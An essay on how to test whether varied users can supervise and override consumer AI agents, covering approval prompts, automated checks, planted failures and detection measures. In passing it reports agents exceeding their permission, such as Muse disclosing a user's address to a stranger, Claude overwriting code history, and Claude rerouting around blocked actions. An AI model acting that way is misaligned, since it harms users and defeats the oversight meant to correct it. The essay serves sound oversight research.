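# Testing whether different people can supervise and override AI agents

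## What it takes to supervise and override an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on software, accounts or devices. For example, it can go beyond listing train times, as a chatbot can, and buy the ticket. Two such agents for the general public appeared in September 2026. Meta launched Muse, promising in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that "Anyone can use it out of the box, no technical experience required". OpenAI followed with Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI first limited Dots to its more expensive subscriptions, but by 2 December subscribers to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan had them too (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

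Agents sometimes make mistakes that matter. TechSpot describes an incident in which the AI agent Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited the stranger over. The safety of these products depends largely on a person noticing such mistakes and stopping them. Supervising an agent means following what it is doing or about to do well enough to judge whether it should continue. Overriding it means stopping, changing or reversing an action so that the person's own decision takes effect. Some people are better placed to do this than others. The user may be a software engineer at a desk, a blind person listening to a screen reader, someone working in a second language, or a clerk who is afraid to contradict the boss. The way to find out whether all of them can do it is to watch them use the agent when it goes wrong.

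The example throughout is a family that pays £180 a month for gas and electricity and asks an agent to find something cheaper. The agent compares tariffs, finds a two-year contract at £165 a month, fills in the form and is about to accept. The contract has a £400 exit fee. The family plans to move in six months to a house where it cannot keep the contract, so it would save £90 and then pay £400. The agent's choice is not absurd, since the contract is cheaper by the month and the agent may have no way of knowing about the move. Accepting is still a critical action, meaning one that would do serious or irreversible harm if it were wrong and nobody stopped it. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* makes the same distinction for broadband, between letting an AI find a better deal and letting it sign you up with a new provider.

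### The means of supervision

The most familiar means is the approval prompt, a message in which the agent asks a person to allow or refuse an action before taking it. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral AI, stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* lists three answers the user can give: "Continue" allows this one action, "Always allow" permits that type of action for the rest of the session, and "Decline" cancels it. Other products let the user choose how often the agent asks. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people can run on their own machines, has three settings, according to its *Approvals, plan mode, and review*: ask before every use of a tool, ask only before changes, or never ask. Under the middle setting, the energy agent could read a hundred tariffs without asking but would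 stop for approval at the form.

In plan review, which comes earlier, the agent lays out its intended steps and the person corrects them before work starts. If the plan were "compare tariffs, pick the lowest monthly price, sign up", the family could add that they are moving and want no exit fee. The problem is easiest to fix at this stage, but a plan drawn up before the search cannot include the terms of a contract the agent has not yet found. Some agents do not offer plan review. Mistral's Work starts without a plan to approve, though it often asks a clarifying question first if the task is not trivial.

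A live progress display shows the work as it happens. Work shows a checklist that fills up step by step, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool the agent uses, with its input and output. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent let users switch between a list of its activity and a view of its desktop. These displays are detailed, but they protect users only while they are watching.

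People can interrupt an agent in several ways besides stopping it completely. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by the mental effort they demand, using the example of a self-parking car. The driver can halt the car until a group of children has passed, take the wheel, or change a setting for this one manoeuvre, such as how far from a tree the car must turn. The family could likewise pause the agent until both parents are home, fill in the form themselves, or tell the agent to skip contracts with exit fees in this search. Herrmann wants the automated process to be able to resume afterwards, which an emergency stop does not allow. That seems right for agents too, because a family that can only end the whole search has a reason not to intervene.

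Undo reverses an action that has already taken effect. Restoring an earlier version of a file is easy if the software kept one. Once an action has reached somebody else's system, the agent's maker usually cannot promise to reverse it. Mistral AI warns users that there is "no guarantee" the stop button will halt a running action, and that they should treat one that has reached an outside system as done. The family could undo the energy contract by cancelling it during a cooling-off period, if the law or the supplier grants one and they notice the fee before it ends.

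Automated checks use a second program to review an agent's actions before they take effect. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes such a reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. It aims to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, or taking destructive steps that carry a significant risk of irreversible damage. Requests for approval to operate ordinary apps on the user's computer still go to the user. A check of this type would probably approve the energy contract, because the problem is a fact about the family, and nothing about an ordinary contract with an ordinary supplier looks like theft or sabotage.

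### How Dots and Muse ask for approval

Both products combine approval prompts with automated checks. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or pass it to the user. An automated check therefore determines which questions the user sees. Users can also read a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, which comes close to plan review, and can disconnect a service at any time. But Muse keeps working after people close the app, so users will often first see its work in a prompt, without having seen the steps that led to it.

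Dots need approval for purchases too. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the payment card on a screen, then confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. A fingerprint proves who approved the purchase but not that they understood it, and a screen showing items, a total and a card has no obvious place for a fee that falls due only if the customer leaves. Users can inspect a Dot's computer while it works. When a Dot does unrequested research, it has read-only tools, and any follow-up action is checked separately. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users define what Dots may do on their own, partly through "Custom Rules".

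For undoing a purchase, both companies mostly point to protections in the payment system. Purchases through OpenAI's Wallet keep the card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and Muse purchases through the payment service Link come with free returns on eligible goods. Neither protection seems to help much with an exit fee the customer agreed to.

Both companies also want fewer prompts. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The person then judges a rule, perhaps weeks in advance, rather than the contract in front of them. A limit of £200 a month on household bills sounds prudent, but it would allow the £165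 contract.

### The five steps of an override

A product can have all of these controls and the family can still end up with the wrong contract. Five things have to happen for an override to work, and any of them can fail in the energy example.

1. The signal reaches the person. The mother set up the agent, so the approval prompt goes to her phone, which is off during a flight. The father is at home and gets nothing. The agent goes ahead without an answer, as OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent could in some cases.
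2. They notice it. The prompt gives the new monthly price in large type and the exit fee in a grey line underneath. The mother sees £165 and approves.
3. They understand it. She reads the grey line, "early termination charge: £400", takes it for a penalty on customers who do not pay their bills, and approves.
4. They act in time. This version of the agent does not ask, but shows its progress and carries on. She understands the fee perfectly well and is still hunting for the stop button when the form goes off.
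5. The system obeys them. She presses stop with seconds to spare, and the chat window shows that the agent has stopped. A browser session on its cloud computer is still running and submits the form anyway.

The fourth step depends on the time margin, which is the time left before an action takes effect minus the time a person needs to perceive, judge and stop it. Suppose the agent sends the form 20 seconds after the fee appears on screen, and the mother needs 5 seconds to notice the fee, 15 to work out what it means and 10 to find the button. Her margin is 20 − (5 + 15 + 10) = −10 seconds, so she can't stop the form in time, however careful she is. With the same agent, someone who needs 12 seconds in total has a margin of 8 seconds. A prompt that waits for an answer removes this time limit, though the supplier may still withdraw the offer.

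Because every step depends on the ones before it, small weaknesses add up. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, the whole override succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A test that records only whether the contract went through would not show which step failed. All five versions of the family end up with the same contract, but each needs a different repair: notifying a second person, enlarging the text, using plainer words, allowing more time, or fixing the software.

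The steps agree well with the most thorough recent account of oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, and is partly a response to laws that require human oversight of high-risk AI. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a stop button is not enough. It names three preconditions for monitoring, which match the first three steps: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly.

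They name two more for intervention, which fit the steps less closely. Oversight capability is whether the person is able to act, which includes skill, authority, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation. Intervention feasibility is whether an action is available that would deal with the risk without taking too much effort, time or money. The mother who misses the stop button may lack the skill to find it, which is a problem of capability, or the agent may have given her too little time, which is a problem of feasibility. The last step, the system obeying, also falls under feasibility, since a stop button that doesn't work is not an available intervention. A list of steps can hide some problems of capability. A person may see the fee, understand it and have plenty of time, but still not press anything because someone else in the household handles contracts.

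Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework for high-risk uses in which an organisation assigns and trains its overseers, and they tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Nobody trains a family to oversee its energy agent, but the framework does allow one person to be both user and overseer, and its preconditions seem just as necessary at home, though harder to meet. The framework is based on existing research, expert discussion and those four applications, which are good support for a checklist of what can go wrong but do not measure how often each problem occurs.

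The same researchers warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Consumer agents could easily create this illusion. OpenAI's Wallet records what the user allowed with every approval, so if a mother misread the grey line and approved the fee with her fingerprint, the record would show that she had allowed it.

### Human-factors evaluation

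Human-factors evaluation measures how well people and a system perform together. It developed around aircraft, nuclear plants and other places where people watch over automation. To evaluate an AI agent, researchers give people a task and an agent, arrange for the agent to be wrong at some point, and observe whether the person's decision takes effect. They also need cases where the agent is right, because a person who refuses everything will stop the bad energy contract and every good one. Refusing or interrupting a correct action is called a false stop. The test design should include statistics that account for both false stops and failures to stop a wrong action.

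Companies already collect other evidence about their agents, but it can't replace a test of whether people can supervise them. A capability benchmark, for example, measures whether the agent can do the task. It might show that the agent picks a suitable contract for 97 families in 100, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the other three families would catch the mistake.

A satisfaction survey records what people thought of the product. The mother who approved the contract in two seconds might give the product five stars for convenience, since she would fill in the survey half a year before the £400 bill arrived. A question about control, such as "Did you feel in charge?", also records a feeling, and that feeling could be strongest in someone who never noticed that anything was wrong.

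An accessibility checklist is more relevant because it covers whether disabled people can use the controls at all, including whether every button has a label that a screen reader can speak and whether the text has enough contrast. An agent that fails these checks may shut some users out at the first step. Users can still run into problems later with an agent that passes. For example, an approval prompt may have perfect labels, but a screen reader may read out forty seconds of tariff details before it reaches the exit fee. If the "Approve" button is available from the start, a user can approve before hearing about the fee.

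## Why results from one kind of user do not hold for others

Suppose a company tests the energy agent on 200 software engineers, and 180 of them stop the contract with the exit fee. The company still doesn't know whether a retired couple, someone using a screen reader or a parent with a crying baby would stop it. The case for testing them too is that whether an override works depends on the person, the agent and the situation together, and people differ in the abilities they need to use it. Researchers also mostly recruit from a narrow part of the population, while companies offer the agents to nearly all of it.

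### Person, agent and situation

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that to reduce risk by overseeing an AI system, a person needs the power to change what it does, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. They group the factors that help or hinder oversight into the design of the system, the characteristics of the person and the circumstances, which interact. One of their examples is a split-second option to overwrite an output, which a quick tester could use but a slower user could not.

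This account assumes that the person already knows "what a stop button is or how to operate a computer". Some users of Muse, which Meta launched as an agent "Built for Everyone", may not know these things.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. Two of the six contained a silent defect, an error that the visible checks missed. Participants caught 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, and the rate rose with experience. Beginners in Python caught 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The rate also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, and by the order of tasks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

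The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so those percentages amount to about 2 defects out of 12 and 8 out of 14. If beginners had caught one more defect, their rate would have risen from 17% to 25%. The finding that advanced programmers caught more defects is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the difference. Gender and experience with AI agents showed no association with catching defects, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest one. A test therefore needs to divide users only by characteristics that plausibly change one of the five steps of an override.

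Asking people whether they could supervise an AI agent is a poor substitute for testing them. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Who takes the tests and who uses the agents

The participants in that experiment were 19 to 35 years old, knew some Python and could work without prescription glasses, because they had to wear eye-tracking glasses. Other research on supervising agents draws on similar people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) covers agents that operate ordinary programs and websites by reading the screen, clicking and typing. All its participants came from one technology company, and its list of design considerations leaves out accessibility,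 as its authors acknowledge. These samples are unsurprising, since developers took up agents early and are easy for researchers in technology companies to find.

Evaluations in neighbouring fields also tend to draw on a narrow range of users. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews systems that use language models to help people track their emotions. Most of the evaluations it covers recruited on university campuses, and only one focused on people over 60. The review raises the concern that students, who are more used to language models, may work around problems that would stop other users. This seems just as likely with agents.

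User studies often don't report basic facts about who took part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 user studies of systems that explain their output. Of these, 61 gave no ages, and only 34 reported what participants knew about AI. According to *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), such studies rarely include people from outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and 94% of the literature reviews it examined overlooked this. One exception is *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited about 40 people for each of its groups, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and split the Americans by age and dialect. However, its participants used an agent to complete requests rather than trying to catch its mistakes.

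Many people already use agents. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). They also spend money through it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits.

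It is less clear how varied those users are. Rijo's *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey, conducted before Muse, which found that 8% of American adults used AI agents. The public relations firm that published the survey sells services for getting brands into AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) reports that 66% of people aged 18 to 29 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. AI use also rose with income, from 40% of households earning under $25,000 to 77% of those earning $150,000 or more, according to June 2025 census figures in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

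Testing agents only on young, educated people becomes harder to justify as agents are built into products that people already have. Early users of agents are probably younger and richer than average, so a company could argue that such a sample suits them. But *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that adoption of an assistant built into a shopping platform rose with age and was higher among women. The users of an agent inside a bank's app would presumably be the bank's existing customers.

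### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a much larger experiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know whether its coding agent, Claude Code, could safely stop asking users to approve its actions one by one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

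Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. This is a planted failure, a wrong action that researchers insert into a test, without real consequences, to see whether the participant stops it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals give all four combinations:

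| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed about the same. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who click fastest may also be the ones who reach the fiftieth prompt.

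The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them more careless than real users. The post also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. Still, 13.6% is so low that accounting for these problems probably wouldn't make the approval prompt an adequate safeguard for this kind of work.

Anthropic gives no breakdown by user group. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart whose caption calls the testers "paid developers", and the post calls them professional testers. Nothing shows whether beginners did worse than experts, or whether anyone used a screen reader or worked in a second language.

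An average like 13.6% fits many different populations. Take some hypothetical figures. If nine tenths of users refuse 14.9% of dangerous commands and the other tenth refuse 2%, the overall rate is

0.9 × 14.9% + 0.1 × 2% = 13.6%.

In a sample of 1,053, that would be about 141 refusals from 948 people and 2 from the remaining 105. Someone in the smaller group would be seven times less likely to stop the command, but the overall rate would be the same as if everyone were equally likely to stop it. The overall rate also depends on who is in the sample. If the smaller group grew to 40% of users, the rate would drop to 9.7% even though no one had become less careful. And if the vendor had recruited nobody from that group, no reanalysis of the data could reveal the problem.

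### Automated checks in place of people

One response is to stop relying on people to supervise agents, as Anthropic has largely done. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and on 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. In this mode, when an automated check blocks an action, Claude looks for another route.

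In the experiment, adding a tester's refusal to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check also doesn't depend on the user's eyesight, vocabulary or confidence, so it may most help the people whom prompts protect least. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for were also less common in auto mode (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%), though the people who chose each mode may have differed in other ways. Willison accepts that the check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

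But some decisions still come to the user. Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Claude sometimes asks the user to allow an action that the check has blocked. Users still judge plans, which they reject far more often than single commands. Anthropic also recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. These remaining decisions are fewer but harder, and differences between people could matter more for them than for the routine commands that the check now handles.

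The check is also weak at judging what the user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so a malicious page is less able to mislead it. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

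In the energy example, a check built this way would miss both the exit fee on the supplier's page and the family's plan to move. The testers in the experiment had no private knowledge like the family's plan, because they were working on somebody else's code, so the comparison left out the one advantage that users have over any check. Sometimes users haven't decided what they want. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of a computer-use agent, found that people's criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed.

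In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the current design of agents weakens human oversight, and that developers should give the overseer's needs the same importance as the agent's capability. Users must pursue their own goal while judging each step. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and people tend to accept the suggestions they are shown. Over months of use, they practise the underlying task less and become worse at judging it, so that, in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If a company then trains its agent on users' approvals, it may reward the agent for whatever tired users let through.

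Their remedies for developers include asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and grouping related actions into a single review. Organisations that use agents should schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Its argument about attention fits Anthropic's experiment well. Its argument about lasting loss of skill relies on users' own accounts and on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The paper describes the training loop as a risk but does not measure it. Still, if the argument about skill is right, someone who passes a test in the first week may fail it six months later, so a result may not hold even for the same person. The organisational remedies suit an office much better than a home.

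A company can combine the two approaches by letting an automated check handle shell commands and redesigning the few remaining decisions so that more people can make them well.

### Variation within groups

Sceptics can also argue that people within a group differ more than groups differ from each other, so dividing users into groups explains little. *Looks Fine to Me* partly supports this. Sixteen of its 36 participants caught one silent defect but missed the other, and the choice of task mattered more than skill in Python.

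Two groups of users can differ in safety even when the difference between their averages is smaller than the spread within each group, which makes group membership a poor guide to what an individual will do. Suppose sighted users need 20 seconds on average to judge and stop an action and screen-reader users need 25, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 8 seconds in both groups. Many screen-reader users will be faster than many sighted users. But if the action takes effect after 30 seconds and the times follow a normal distribution, about 11% of sighted users and 27% of screen-reader users will be too slow to stop it, so a 5-second difference in the average more than doubles the share of users who run out of time.

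Broad labels can hide differences between users. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) reports what people with cognitive impairment and their caregivers thought about ways of making generative AI safer for users with impairment. Users with mild impairment put their own judgement and dignity first, while caregivers put controlling risk first. The data showed little of this disagreement when impairment was severe, because these users had stopped giving opinions and caregivers judged the system for them. An average for "people with cognitive impairment" would hide these differences. A test should use narrower groups whose members share something that changes how they supervise an agent, and should record who actually made the decision.

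### Design for everyone

Designing controls that work for everyone helps with this problem, and could perhaps avoid it entirely. For instance, a prompt that waits for an answer removes the 30-second limit in the example above for both sighted and blind users, which leaves less to test.

More capable agents won't necessarily work better for every user. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that assist blind and visually impaired people, argues against the claim that general-purpose agents will eventually solve accessibility by themselves. It concludes from an analysis of 778 task instances that many failures came from wrong assumptions about how users check results, what errors they can tolerate, what pace suits them and how much the agent should do alone. An agent that acts more confidently and independently can make things worse for a user who can't see the mistake. Similarly, Mitchell and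 colleagues welcome better tools and explanations but don't expect them to fix a mismatch between what a user can do and how the system works.

Designers also can't tell whether the controls work for other people by trying them themselves. Yet something similar happens even in accessibility research. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a literature review, found that many studies used students, developers or their own authors as participants, often in place of the intended users, and that some reported no participants.

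Some design choices help one user at another's expense. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* considers a safeguard that builds human oversight into the system and, in practice, hands decisions to the caregiver. This may be right for someone who can no longer judge the AI's output, but it takes decisions away from someone with a mild impairment who could have made them. A company that tested the feature only with caregivers would probably consider it a success.

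## Designing the test: planted failures and what to measure

A nurse, a teenager and a pensioner with poor eyesight may all have to set the same insulin pump, and a wrong dose can kill. Regulators therefore expect makers of medical devices to watch the intended users operate the device and show that they can do so safely. The resulting methods are the best starting point for testing AI agents, although an agent is much less predictable than a pump.

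### Critical tasks in medical devices

The American guidance is the Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It concentrates on critical tasks, which are user tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Manufacturers choose these tasks mainly by the severity of the harm rather than its probability, because it is very hard to estimate how often people will make a mistake. The guidance describes each use as a cycle in which a person perceives information, interprets it and acts, which matches three of the five steps of an override (noticing, understanding and acting). It also counts inaction as a possible use error, which suits agents because a supervisor can do harm just by letting an agent carry on.

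IEC (2020), which publishes the international standard IEC 62366-1, describes a similar process. *What Is IEC 62366?*, by Jama Software, which sells record-keeping software to manufacturers, outlines the stages. The manufacturer describes the users and the places of use, identifies hazards, and writes scenarios in which an error could lead to harm. It then selects scenarios for a final test and has to justify both what it includes and what it leaves out. Before that, it runs "formative" tests to find faults while it can still change the design. The final "summative" test checks whether the intended users can use the finished product safely, and the manufacturer traces every error and close call to its cause. Testers of agents should keep the two kinds of test separate, because a test that leads to a redesign can't also show that the redesign works.

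The method needs some changes because an agent, unlike a pump, may respond differently to the same input. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance. Researchers can still list the consequences that matter. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) names financial transfers, deletion, the handling of credentials such as passwords, changes to permissions, and messages to outsiders. The energy agent could reach a contract in many ways, but they all end with it accepting the terms.

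Researchers also need to run the agent many times on the same task before they recruit anyone. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed on every trial, so one clean run is weak evidence of reliability. If the agent ignores an exit fee in three of fifty runs of the energy search, for example, that is a good failure to plant because real users will meet it.

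Finally, an agent may change after it has been tested. When the model behind a device can change between releases, Jama Software recommends that each release come with a new evaluation or a recorded reason why the old one still holds. Similarly, the FDA sometimes lets manufacturers of modified devices submit a rationale in place of a new test if they have objective evidence that their risk controls still work (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). For an agent, that evidence might be that the approval prompt still shows the same facts at the same moment. If a new version condenses each contract into one sentence, the old results about noticing the fee no longer apply.

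### The procedure

Designing the test starts with a list of the agent's critical actions. FDA slides on human factors recommend combining desk methods, such as expert review, with evidence from users, such as interviews and simulated use. They also point to databases of reported incidents. For an agent, recorded runs and customer complaints serve the same purpose as those databases.

For each critical action, the researchers then write down what the user must perceive, judge and do. Here is how that might look for the energy agent:

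| Critical action | Perceive | Judge | Do | Failure to plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a contract | Price, length, exit fee | Will the family stay for two years? | Decline, or exclude exit fees | £400 exit fee |
| Send a message | Recipient, text, attachments | Does the recipient need all of this? | Edit or withhold it | Bank statement attached to a meter reading |
| Cancel a direct debit | Payee, date | Does the family still owe anything? | Postpone it | Cancellation before the final bill |

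The table can expose a problem before anyone takes part. If the screen never shows whether a final bill is due, no user can judge the cancellation, and the designers should fix the screen before running the test.

The tasks should give participants a reason to care and some relevant knowledge that the agent lacks. For example, participants could start by reading a page about the family that mentions the move in six months among details such as the children's schools and the broken boiler. The tasks should also allow participants to do something else while the agent works. *Sidekick* (2026), which drew on three experts in computer-use agents and 15 users of other generative AI tools, found that people often either watch these agents or leave them to run in the background. A test in which everyone watches the agent for half an hour covers only the first kind of use.

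The researchers then plant failures among correct actions. For example, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and let through 94.1% of the required ones.

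One of Yan's seven planted actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of those 34 people approved it, perhaps because they thought it helpful. If the call is excluded, the share of planted actions they blocked rises from 60% to 68%. A planted failure should therefore be something that participants themselves would call wrong once they understood it, which a small pilot can check.

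Some of the correct actions should resemble the failures. If the only contract with an exit fee is the bad one, a person who refuses everything with a fee looks perceptive. A second contract might have a fee that expires in three months, well before the move, so refusing it because of the fee would be a false stop.

It also helps to plant both silent and obvious failures. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed. Someone who stops the obvious failure but misses the silent one probably has trouble noticing problems. Someone who lets even the obvious one through may have trouble with the controls, or may not feel entitled to use them. A website can also be the source of a failure, for example through a pre-ticked box for boiler insurance. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines how people oversee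 agents on pages designed to mislead.

Nobody coaches participants during the session, and they get only the instructions that real customers get. When someone asks "Should I approve this?", the researcher answers "Do what you would do at home", whether the action is right or wrong. Thinking aloud is useful in formative tests, but it slows people down and may make them more careful, so it doesn't belong in a session that measures time.

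Researchers use the debrief to find out why each error happened. RegDesk, a consultancy, summarises the FDA's advice as asking open, neutrally worded questions, first about the device overall and then about each critical task. "What do you remember about the contract?" can show that a participant never saw the fee, whereas "Did you see the exit fee?" encourages them to say yes. The researcher should wait until after these questions to show the prompt again, ask what the fee means, and then reveal that it was planted.

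### Choices in running the test

Planted failures should be rare, because people pay less attention to an agent that has been right for a long time. But if only one action in a hundred fails, a long session yields a single observation. Published designs range from one dangerous command per session in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers to 7 of 18 actions in Yan's. When failures are frequent, people learn to look for them. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. A sensible compromise is to let, say, twenty correct actions go by, plant one silent failure, and use only that one to estimate what people would stop in ordinary use. More failures can follow at shorter intervals to show which step breaks down.

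Researchers must also decide whether the agent runs live. If a live agent ignores the exit fee in 3 runs out of 50, only about two people in a group of 30 will encounter the problem, and chance will determine which two. A replayed agent shows everyone the same actions, so it is better for comparing user groups. But it can't respond to unscripted instructions, such as "ignore anything from our old supplier". A person can play the agent instead, as a researcher did for 20 participants in Apple's *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, which covered normal, error-prone and risky runs. This is more flexible, but the researcher won't behave identically every time.

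A replay also stops every time someone presses the stop button, because the researchers built it that way, so it can't show whether the real product would stop. Engineers can test that without participants by pressing stop at many different moments in the real product and checking what happened to the account.

In a laboratory, researchers can record exact timings and watch the participant closely, but it is a poor place to test whether a signal reaches someone, because the participant is sitting in front of the screen waiting for it. At home, people use their own phones, notification settings and assistive technology, and they may be interrupted. One solution is a laboratory session followed by a week at home, during which the agent sends a few prompts at unannounced times from a simulated account. An unsupervised online test is cheaper, and Yan's took participants only about 11 minutes,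 but nobody is there to see why a person approved.

People have to know that they are in a study and what it records, but not that the agent will make mistakes. Yan's consent screen said that the study concerned collaboration with an AI assistant, which was true but revealed little. A warning changes what the test measures, so it is sometimes worth running the test both with and without one. If 85% of people stop the contract when warned and 40% when not, the main problem is attention. If 40% stop it either way, the fee is probably hard to understand or the agent is hard to stop.

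Withholding the study's purpose from participants is easier to justify than lying to them. Researchers shouldn't tell them the agent is reliable, which would be false and would make them trust it more than customers do. The consent form can say that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. The money, accounts and recipients should all be fake, and no planted failure should be frightening in itself, as a message about a relative in hospital would be. Pay shouldn't depend on catching anything. Before participants leave, the researchers should tell them exactly what was planted and that others missed it too, and offer to delete their data. An ethics board should review the plan beforehand. Yan had no access to one and the study had no formal ethics review, though the simulation touched no real accounts.

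### Detection and false stops

The two basic measures are the hit rate, which is the share of planted failures that people stop, and the false-stop rate, which is the same share for correct actions. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of radar research, combines them into one measure of how well people tell wrong actions from right ones:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false stops)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. If people stop wrong actions as often as right ones, d′ is 0.

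Suppose two groups each stop 60% of planted failures, but one also stops 10% of correct actions and the other 40%. Their scores are:

0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

0.25 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.5

The second group is much worse at telling wrong actions from correct ones and compensates by stopping more of both. If 5 of 100 actions are wrong, both groups would stop 3 of those, but the first would also stop about 10 correct actions and the second 38. Anyone whose agent was interrupted that often would be tempted to turn off the prompts. For comparison, the people in Yan's study who approved every action had a d′ of about 1.8.

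The same rates show how willing people are to press stop. The usual measure is c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false stops)], where higher values mean more reluctance. It is about 0.5 for the first group and 0 for the second. A group with a good d′ and a high c can recognise a bad contract but hesitates to refuse it, so clearer text may not help much.

### Confidence without accuracy

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows why a test should record confidence and accuracy separately. The paper reports three studies of traces, the records of steps and reasoning that an agent shows its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used a computer-use agent called Magentic-UI.

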